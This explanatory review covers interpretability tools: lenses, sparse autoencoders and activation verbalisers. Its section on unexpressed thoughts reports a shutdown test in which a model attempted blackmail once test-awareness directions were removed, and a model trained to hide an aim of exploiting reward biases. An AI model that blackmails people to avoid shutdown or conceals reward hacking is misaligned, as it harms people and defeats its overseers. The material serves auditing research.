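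| What was swapped | Trials | Predicted answer came first |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 48 | 42 |
| Months and animals | 96 | 34 |
| Numbers | 48 | 0 |

Swaps mostly failed where the original word appeared only weakly in the readings. The model may handle small numbers without using these word directions, or its direction for a number may differ from the one the lens assigns. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

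### What the swap leaves unchanged

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet a Spanish passage that didn't mention the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations. When asked, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first two kinds of question almost every time and had little effect on the other two tasks.

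The word "Spanish" was about equally common in the readings for all four tasks. A lens reading can therefore be correct even when the model isn't using the corresponding direction for the task, which is the same problem probes have.

Information can also affect the output without appearing in the readings. Sonnet tracks the length of a line to break the next one at the right place. While it did this, the readings contained no numbers, and swapping the forties for the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

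To test how much the model relies on word directions in general, the researchers removed the ten most active ones at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, and the model's translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance was almost unchanged on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Performance on arithmetic problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

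Gurnee and colleagues compare these directions to a "global workspace", a shared channel that, in one theory of conscious access, makes selected information available to many parts of the brain. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

### Looking for thoughts that a model doesn't express

Auditors can use the lens to form hypotheses about why a model behaved as it did. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a test in which Sonnet, acting as an email assistant, had the chance to blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. Before the model wrote anything, the readings included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The share of runs in which it called the situation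 a test fell from 71% to 3%.

Nanda is cautious about this result because the experiment doesn't separate the effect of silently recognizing a test from the effect of writing that recognition down. Removing those directions also makes the model less likely to write words like "test", and not having written that it is being tested may itself change how the model behaves.

Nanda was more impressed by a test on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 readings even on unrelated prompts, such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared in the readings for a model without the hidden aim, or in those from the logit lens. However, this special training may leave unusually clear traces, so an aim that arose in ordinary training could be harder to find.

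### What the lens can't read

The Jacobian lens can name only concepts written as a single token. When Sonnet read the emails in the blackmail test, the lens could show the fragment "black" but not "blackmail", and for a question involving photosynthesis it showed "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an alternative that covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, it averages the model's activations at the end of short passages leading up to it. This recovered both "blackmail" and "photosynthesis", but like the tuned lens it sometimes jumped ahead to the answer. They also trained a model to produce whole phrases, which comes closer to an activation verbaliser.

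Even a complete list of words would leave out how they relate to one another. For example, a list containing "dog", "man" and "bite" wouldn't show who bit whom.

In roughly the first third of the network, the readings are mostly noise. Either these layers contain little that the model could put into words, or they contain such content in a form the lens can't read. The researchers blended the starting vectors of two country names and measured, without the lens, which country the resulting activations resembled. In the early layers, the activations changed gradually as the blend moved from one country to the other. From about 38% of the way through the network, they switched sharply. So something in the model changes at about the depth where the readings become intelligible, but the earlier layers could still hold content in another form.

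The lens also doesn't capture most of the variation in the activations. About 25 word directions were typically active at once in the middle layers, and together they accounted for at most 10% of the variation. If a word is missing from the readings, the model may still represent and use the concept, as it did with the length of the line.

### Does a tool made of words only find words?

Several critics argue that some of the findings follow from how the lens works. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors point out in their reply that the lens picks out directions with a large influence on later outputs, so it is less surprising that many parts of the model respond to them. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a similar objection in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*. He describes the lens as a measure of the tendency to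 report something, and thinks most of the supposed signs of a workspace have simpler explanations.

This objection is strong against the experiments on reporting. For example, when Sonnet had silently chosen soccer, swapping "soccer" for "rugby" made it say that it had chosen rugby. But the lens selects the "soccer" direction because it makes the model more likely to say "soccer". The objection is weaker against the spider experiment, since a direction that makes the model more likely to say "spider" would not necessarily change the answer from 8 to 6.

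In another experiment, the researchers found directions without using the lens. For each unspoken step in 90 questions, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average for all the steps. They then split the result into a part built from up to 25 word directions and a remainder. The word part made up only about 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they stopped the remainder from altering the word directions in later layers, swapping it succeeded in only 6% of cases. So for these questions, the answers depended mostly on the part that can be put into words. However, all the steps had one-word names, and reasoning about something without a name might look different.

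Attempts to repeat the results on other models have had mixed success. Nanda and two colleagues built a Jacobian lens for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B from just 25 short passages. They reproduced the results on translation and typing mistakes, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. They say this could be due to their own errors or to a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so they couldn't rule out that the directions for the step and the answer were simply related, as those for France and Paris might be.

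On the much older and smaller GPT-2, the LessWrong post *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. The Jacobian lens is expected to be bad at predicting the answer, but it also did worse on a second measure, where the theory behind it suggests it should do better. Too little data is an unlikely explanation, because using 150 passages instead of 30 made little difference, and on Sonnet the Jacobian lens beat the other two lenses with as few as ten. Small models may have fewer intermediate steps to find, but nobody has established how the lens's usefulness depends on model size.

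The experiments on Qwen also show how much the readings depend on the vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Nanda and colleagues noticed that this phrase and three similar ones appeared when the model read ambiguous text, such as a pun or a line of verse without context. When they pushed the activations away from the directions for these phrases, the model recognised puns less often and took a joke about boiled eggs as nutritional advice. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar directions, but that the lens can't show them because no single token matches them.

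## Can activations be split into readable parts?

Lenses can only find directions that match a token in the model's vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own directions from recorded activations, so it can find ones that don't match any single token. It is a small second network that researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. They call the set a dictionary and each direction in it a dictionary unit. They hope the units match the network's features, even if superposition has packed those features into overlapping directions.

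### Rebuilding an activation from a few directions

The encoder, the first half of an SAE, turns an activation x into a code f, which gives a strength for every unit in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU is the rule that changes negative numbers to zero. Each row of W_enc is one unit's list of weights, and b_enc sets how large a weighted sum must be before the unit becomes active. The decoder then multiplies each unit's direction d by its strength and adds up the results, along with a constant list b_dec:

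x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b_dec

Every direction has a length of 1. A dictionary typically has many times more units than the activation has numbers, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token. For example, the residual stream of Llama 3 8B is 4,096 numbers wide. A dictionary with 32 units per number, a common choice, would have 131,072 units, of which perhaps one or two hundred are active at once.

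Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and the rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, an SAE could rebuild activations well by using thousands of units at once, and the code would be no easier to read than the activation.

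In the earlier example of superposition, features A, B and C had the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the dictionary has a unit for each feature, the encoder uses the same directions as its weights, and both constants are zero. For the activation (2, 0), the weighted sums are 2, −1 and −1, so the code is (2, 0, 0). The decoder computes 2 × (1, 0), which reproduces (2, 0) exactly. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.2.

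A strength of 1.95 would give a slightly lower loss of 0.0025 + 0.195 = 0.1975. The penalty therefore makes an SAE underestimate how strongly a unit is present. Many newer designs limit the number of active units instead. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

### From 512 neurons to millions of units

The idea of splitting data into a few parts from a large dictionary came to language-model research from neuroscience, where researchers used it in the 1990s to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to the patterns they do. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic first published in 2024 and reissued in 2026, points out that neurons' activations are now the data being split, whereas in the earlier work the data were natural images and the neurons were the parts.

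In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They recorded 8 billion activations and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units. They chose a simple encoder partly because a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model itself couldn't access.

"Towards Monosemanticity" focuses on one dictionary of 4,096 units. One unit responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the unit. That share rose from 25% when the unit was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so a researcher looking only at neurons would have missed the Arabic feature.

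Researchers label dictionary units in much the same way as they label neurons, then score each label by how well it predicts when the unit is active on new text. One test, called detection, measures how well a language model can use the label to pick out the passages that activate the unit. Another, called fuzzing, measures how well the model can use the label to tell whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the unit.

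In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a person scored neurons and dictionary units on the 14-point rubric without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for units and 0 for neurons. Anthropic's Claude also used the labels to predict which words a unit or neuron made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for units and 58% for neurons, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The dictionary didn't capture everything in the activations. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the real activations with the rebuilt ones, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that its MLP block provides. With a dictionary of 131,072 units and a weaker penalty, it kept 94.5%.

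In 2024, Anthropic trained dictionaries with millions of units on Claude 3 Sonnet, and one unit was the direction behind Golden Gate Claude. OpenAI did similar work on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released a large collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Many researchers hoped that dictionaries would eventually list every feature in a model, which might let them check that the model would never lie.

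### Why the parts are not unique

That hope depends on an activation having one correct set of parts. Suppose A and B are both present at strength 1. Their directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), which also has a length of 1. Coding A and B separately takes two strengths of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single new unit D that points along (0.5, 0.87) can code the same activation with one strength of 1, so the penalty is λ. Both codes rebuild the activation exactly, so the code that uses D has the lower loss.

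A small dictionary may have no room for D, a single unit for A and B together, but a larger one can add it. Suppose that out of 100 inputs, 40 contain only A, 40 contain only B and 20 contain both. Adding D lowers the total penalty from 120λ to 100λ, because the inputs that contain both now activate one unit instead of two. But the unit for A is then active on only 40 of the 60 inputs that contain A, so anyone using it to detect A would miss a third of them.

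The saving depends on the angle between the directions. If A and B were at right angles, D would need a strength of 1.41. If they pointed the same way, D would need a strength of 2 and save nothing. Merging them helps a TopK SAE at any angle, because a TopK SAE limits how many units are active, and D counts as one unit instead of two.

Something similar happens in real dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a unit for words that start with L. If the dictionary also has a unit for "lion", the general unit may not activate on that word. Because of this effect, which researchers call feature absorption, a label that looks correct can have unexpected exceptions.

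Larger dictionaries also make finer distinctions. The 512-unit dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity* had one unit for Base64, and the 4,096-unit dictionary had three. One of the three responded most strongly to letters and another to digits. The third seemed to have no pattern until Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. They suggested that a small dictionary summarises an ideal list of features, and that larger dictionaries come closer to the full list.

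Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found evidence against a single list of basic units. When they added units from larger dictionaries to smaller ones, some improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of activations, so it had been missing information. They also trained SAEs on the directions in other SAEs' dictionaries and found that a large dictionary's units often split into combinations of units from a smaller one, so those larger-dictionary units aren't basic. They suggest either looking for basic units in another way or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

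### Different training runs, different dictionaries

Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only their random starting weights. They matched the units of the two dictionaries one to one and counted a match as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their units in Pythia 160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where each dictionary had 131,000 units. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's units appeared in no other run.

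Some of the units that didn't reappear were easy to interpret. One was for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The closest match the pairing found in the other dictionary was a unit for short strings of characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second dictionary wouldn't have known about the direction for the citations.

Agreement across runs also depends on the SAE's design. SAEs with a penalty on strengths agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies of small dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement. Larger dictionaries agreed less, so enlarging a dictionary doesn't bring separate runs closer to a single list.

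Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 units each on one layer of GPT-2 to see which units fail to reappear in other runs. On average, a unit had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, but most units reappeared either almost always or almost never. The word "substring" appeared in the labels of 38.9% of the units that almost never reappeared, compared with 11.3% of those that nearly always did. Deleting units that almost never reappeared harmed the model's predictions much less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones.

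Together, the unstable units covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. Suppose one run has units along the three axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has units along (0.67, 0.67, 0.33), (−0.67, 0.33, 0.67) and (0.33, −0.67, 0.67). The units in each run are at right angles to one another, so either set can rebuild every point in the space. But no unit in one run has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any unit in the other, so none of them would count as shared.

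Gerasimov and colleagues pooled units from several runs and kept the ones that reappeared most often. The resulting dictionaries were more stable and nearly as good at rebuilding activations. Their contents depend less on luck, but a unit can reappear in every run just because it lowers the loss, as D does.

### Readable units in networks that have learned nothing

A unit can have an accurate label even when the network has learned nothing. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In many cases, the labels for the random networks' units scored about as well as those for the trained networks' units. The gap was smaller in larger models.

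Random networks can have readable units because their input is still text. A random network turns the word "file" into similar numbers each time it occurs, so an SAE can learn a unit for it and a language model can label that unit correctly. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random starting vector, the labels' scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

The units did differ in how abstract they were. In trained networks, units in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, whereas in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and similarly found many units for single tokens, but couldn't make much sense of the rest. So a high label score shows that the label fits the unit, but a researcher needs other evidence that the network learned to represent what the label describes.

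Researchers can't check a real dictionary against the correct list of features, because nobody has that list. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues therefore used artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They built these from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. Some directions were much more common than others, as seems true of real models. Four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

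In a second experiment, they trained SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B with some parts held at or near their random starting values. These did almost as well as ordinary SAEs on standard tests:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few units | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

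One of the restricted versions let each unit's direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. That limit is loose enough that a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its start. Good results from this version show that an SAE can pass these tests while its units point well away from any real feature, but they don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

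### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

If dictionary units match the concepts a model uses, they should make those concepts easier to detect. Two teams tested this in 2025, and both had hoped SAEs would outperform other methods.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safety training. They expected a detector that used a few dictionary units to work better on these datasets than an ordinary linear probe, which can pick up any accidental pattern in its training data.

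The linear probe had an AUROC of over 0.999 on the new data. No single unit from the original dictionaries could separate even the training prompts well. A combination of about 20 units could, but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. On the new data, a linear probe on the rebuilt activations also had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.05 lower than one on the original activations, so the SAEs had lost some of the relevant information.

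Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a broader comparison with 113 datasets. For each dataset, they trained several kinds of probe, chose the one that did best on a validation set, and measured its performance on separate test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the candidates. SAE probes did best on the validation set for 14 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. This can happen when a new candidate does best on validation data partly by luck.

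They also tested conditions that might favor SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and mislabeled some examples. SAEs brought no average improvement in any of these cases, and often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In the LessWrong post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels recall that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong enough method for comparison.

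The results don't show why SAEs did worse. "Harmful intent" may not be a basic concept for the model. In that case, a good dictionary would have no unit for it, though a probe could still detect it by combining many directions. Or it may be a basic concept that the SAE failed to learn. Smith and colleagues thought that several causes probably contributed, but concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field. Their team gave basic SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool.

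### Finding what nobody was looking for

In reply, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the disappointing results all come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept. Researchers can't train a probe for a property they haven't thought of, but an SAE needs no labels, so they can look through its active units for concepts they didn't expect.

When Smith and colleagues looked for units that separated harmful from harmless prompts, one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They removed such differences before comparing the SAEs with a linear probe. This also helped the probe, which beat the SAEs.

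Simpler methods can compete with SAEs even here. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by training an ordinary probe and reading the texts it scored highest. This works when the researcher has two groups of texts to compare. The case for SAEs is stronger when the researcher has only one puzzling response and no obvious comparison.

### Features that form curves

Another problem with SAEs, unrelated to training, is that they are built on the assumption that a feature is a direction, with more of the feature meaning a greater strength. That fits a property like "this text is in French", but not the days of the week. If Monday were at 1 on a line and Sunday at 7, they would be as far apart as possible even though they are neighbours. On a circle, each day can sit between its two neighbours, but a circle needs at least two dimensions.

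Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features with more than one dimension in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Any two separate features can be combined into a two-dimensional one, so they needed a stricter definition. They count a two-dimensional feature only if it can't be split into two parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might fail the first condition, and breeds of dog might fail the second. Points around a circle satisfy both, because knowing one coordinate narrows down the other.

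The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to place many units around a circle. A point on a circle of radius 1, halfway between two units at right angles, is at (0.71, 0.71). Coding it with both units takes a total strength of 1.41, but a unit pointing straight at it needs only 1. Engels and colleagues grouped SAE units with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shape of the result. They found circles for days and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggested that these models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

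Researchers call shapes like these manifolds. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show that an SAE can represent a manifold either with a small group of units that together span the whole shape, or with units that each cover a different part of it.

Tiling can make the shape hard to recognise from the units' labels. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". One SAE represented this curve with 23 units, whose labels included words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation", and descriptions of triangles. Most of these labels may well have been accurate, but a reader would not guess from them that the units were related to rhyme.

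Curves also affect steering. If the days of the week lie on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and each day about 51 degrees further round, Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). The point halfway along the straight line between them is (0.05, 0.22), which is close to the centre and far from the point for any day. Moving along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. Goodfire tested this on a small network that predicts pictures of a car in a valley. Steering along the fitted curve moved the car smoothly up and down the hill, whereas steering in a straight line produced garbled pictures or made the car jump.

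Several methods from 2026 search for curved features or trace their shape. Goodfire found the rhyme curve with an automatic search that it hasn't yet described in detail. Wurgaft and colleagues average a model's activations for each value of a concept, such as each weekday, and fit a smooth curve through the averages. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activation space into regions, each with its own centre and its own few directions of variation. This suits curves because a short enough piece of a curve is almost straight.

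### Is the week really a circle?

A smooth curve can pass through the activations for the seven days of the week even if the model doesn't use the space between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether it does in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the output barely changed near each day, then changed quickly on the way to the next. Wurgaft and colleagues had seen smooth changes, but they steered at a late layer, where there was little computation left to sharpen the difference between days.

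Gupta and colleagues then looked at whether the points between days might represent something. An obvious candidate was the time of day, with late Monday lying closer to Tuesday. Clock times shifted the activation in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a separate direction for early and late changed it by one to two hours.

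When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved from one day's position straight towards the centre of the circle, so it didn't fill the gap between the two days either. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters once the researchers had removed the shift that the context gave to all seven days.

The weekdays therefore look more like seven separate states arranged in a circle, so a dictionary with one unit per day would leave out less than it would if the circle were continuous. It still wouldn't capture that Monday is next to Tuesday. The week is an easy case for this argument, because language has names for the seven days but none for the points between them. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether colors, which vary continuously, behave the same way.

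Models may not use the circle for calendar arithmetic, either. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, which found that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. A model can arrange the days in a circle because neighbouring days appear in similar texts, and still calculate in another way.

### Sparse autoencoders in late 2026

Few researchers now expect an SAE to produce a single correct list of a model's features, but many still use SAEs to explore. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), a set of informal research notes, describes how the company uses them in safety work. Its researchers find transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, look at which units were active, and pick out those that might reflect a general tendency, such as distress or awareness of being tested. They can then use these units as probes on other transcripts.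 This combines the two approaches, since researchers use the SAE to find a candidate property and then monitor it.

The main practical difficulty is the amount of reading. If 64 units are active on each token, a response of 1,000 tokens produces 64,000 unit activations, many of them about grammar or punctuation. One remedy in the notes is to average the residual stream over a whole conversation turn and train an SAE on the averages, which leaves only 64 active units to read per turn. In one example, a model wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The most active units in an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active unit in the SAE trained on averages was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

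The averaging loses some detail. Given only the active units, a language model identified the right turn among ten candidates 95% of the time with ordinary units and 74% with averaged ones. But in 77% of cases, it chose the averaged units over the ordinary ones as a complete description of a turn.

Other researchers are changing the objective SAEs are trained on. The usual loss rewards an SAE for reconstructing all of an activation, including parts that later layers don't use. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (November 2026) instead trains each layer's units to predict the next layer's units, starting from the model's output and working backwards. This should favor units that affect the output, but it doesn't by itself guarantee a unique set of units.

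SAEs also have more competition than they did in 2023, when single neurons looked almost unreadable. If neurons are as sparse a basis as Arora and colleagues found, researchers may not need a dictionary for MLP blocks. The residual stream has no neurons of its own, so the case for a learned dictionary is stronger there. At Goodfire, Cammarata argues for reading neurons directly and others work on curves, but the company still considers SAEs valuable for breaking a model into features at scale without labels.

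## Can a language model describe activations in words?

Reading a response through a sparse autoencoder can mean going through tens of thousands of unit labels. An activation verbaliser, a language model that describes activations, reduces this to a few sentences. The two main kinds are activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation, and natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation without being given a question. Both usually start as copies of the target model, the model whose activations they describe. The activation can go straight into layers that already compute with vectors of the same length, so it doesn't have to be written out as digits.

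### Asking questions about an activation

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure:

1. Run the target model on a text and save the residual stream at one layer, for one or more tokens.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that gives the layer number, a placeholder for each saved activation, and a question, such as whether the text is positive.
3. Run the oracle on this prompt, and after its second layer add each saved activation to the residual stream at its placeholder.
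4. Let the oracle write its answer.

If h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the saved one, and |v| means the length of v, the new activation is:

h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

Suppose h is (0, 2) and v is (30, 40). The length of v is 50, so rescaling it to the length of h gives (1.2, 1.6). Adding this to h gives h′ = (1.2, 3.6). The oracle therefore receives the direction of v but not its size. Karvonen and colleagues add v to h instead of replacing h with it because replacement made the activations grow excessively during training.

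They trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about an assistant's instructions. For example, the assistant has instructions to talk like a pirate, and the oracle has to describe its tone from the activations.
- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true.
- Requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the saved activations. These need no labels, so any text will do.

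The tests were quite different. One used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The word was in neither the prompt nor the response, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from a model with this kind of extra training. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a task about secret instructions, the gap was smaller, at 59% against 52%.

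Another test used models trained on invented biographies. The oracle received activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name and had to answer questions about that person, such as what their favorite food was. Oracles for three open models averaged about 14% accuracy, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Karvonen and colleagues also gave oracles the difference between a model's activations before and after extra training. The oracles could often identify the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice, and did about as well as a method that needed tuning for each task.

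### The answer may come from the text

An oracle can answer correctly without reading anything about the target model's reasoning. Suppose the activation comes from the end of a film review. The oracle might recover the words "dull from start to finish" from it and infer that the review is negative. Its answer would be right even if the target model had not represented the review's sentiment. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem text inversion.

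Large probes have a similar problem, since a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself. An oracle is far more powerful than any ordinary probe and can process language before its training starts. A high score on questions about sentiment or topic may therefore show only that the activation preserves some of the text, from which the oracle can infer the answer.

The secret-word task avoids this, because reconstructing the text can't reveal a word that isn't in it. But for most questions people want to ask about a model, such as why it is about to change its answer, the surrounding text contains many relevant clues.

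### Describing an activation without a question

Oracles also need training questions with known answers, and nobody has a complete answer to what an activation encodes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic avoid this by testing whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token's starting vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model that stops at the layer h came from, reads the description and converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate, ĥ. Training tries to make the average squared distance between them as small as possible:

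loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

This resembles a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of text in the middle instead of a list of unit strengths. The researchers first scale every activation to a length of 1. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, where h̄ is the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of |h − h̄|²)

A reconstructor that always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6). The squared distance between them is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the average squared error is also 0.08, and activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.4 from their mean, the variance explained is 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8.

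Copies of the target model can't do either job without further training. The verbaliser writes nonsense at first because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by cutting texts off at random points and having Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at each cut. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This training alone brought the variance explained to about 0.3 to 0.4.

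The next stage uses no summaries. It trains the verbaliser with reinforcement learning, because text can't change in tiny steps and gradients alone aren't enough. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each gets a higher reward the smaller the reconstructor's error is. Training then makes the better descriptions more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary gradient descent. The variance explained rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of training steps doubled, and reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors.

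### Why the descriptions can be false

The loss compares two lists of numbers and doesn't depend on what the text means. If the verbaliser wrote "banana" for every French text and the reconstructor turned "banana" into the right activation for French, the loss would be low but the description would be useless. Something like this happened in some early runs without the summaries, which produced garbled text even as the variance explained rose. Starting from readable summaries and penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from them makes such a private code less likely but doesn't rule it out.

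Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse with the altered descriptions, so it was mostly using their ordinary meaning. The writing in the descriptions still got steadily worse during training, because nothing rewarded good writing.

A readable description can also be false. Suppose a text is about Korean royal records, and the verbaliser names a chronicle that the text never mentions. If the reconstructor turns that name into an activation close to the one for Korean royal records in general, the false claim lowers the loss nearly as much as a true one would.

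Researchers call such inventions confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the original text. A substantial share of the claims were false. In all three models studied, that share stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. Claims about a text's theme were the most reliable, followed by names, then details such as quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text's subject.

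The researchers compared the description at the last token of each text with those at the nine tokens before it, and found that claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to show whether any single claim was true.

These checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Researchers are most interested in claims about what the model is planning or suspects, which can't be checked against the text.

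### From rabbit to mouse

Researchers can test a claim about a model's plan by changing the plan and seeing whether the model's behavior changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the line break, before the model had written anything, mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and used the difference to steer the model at the line break only.

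With enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have made that word more likely anywhere.

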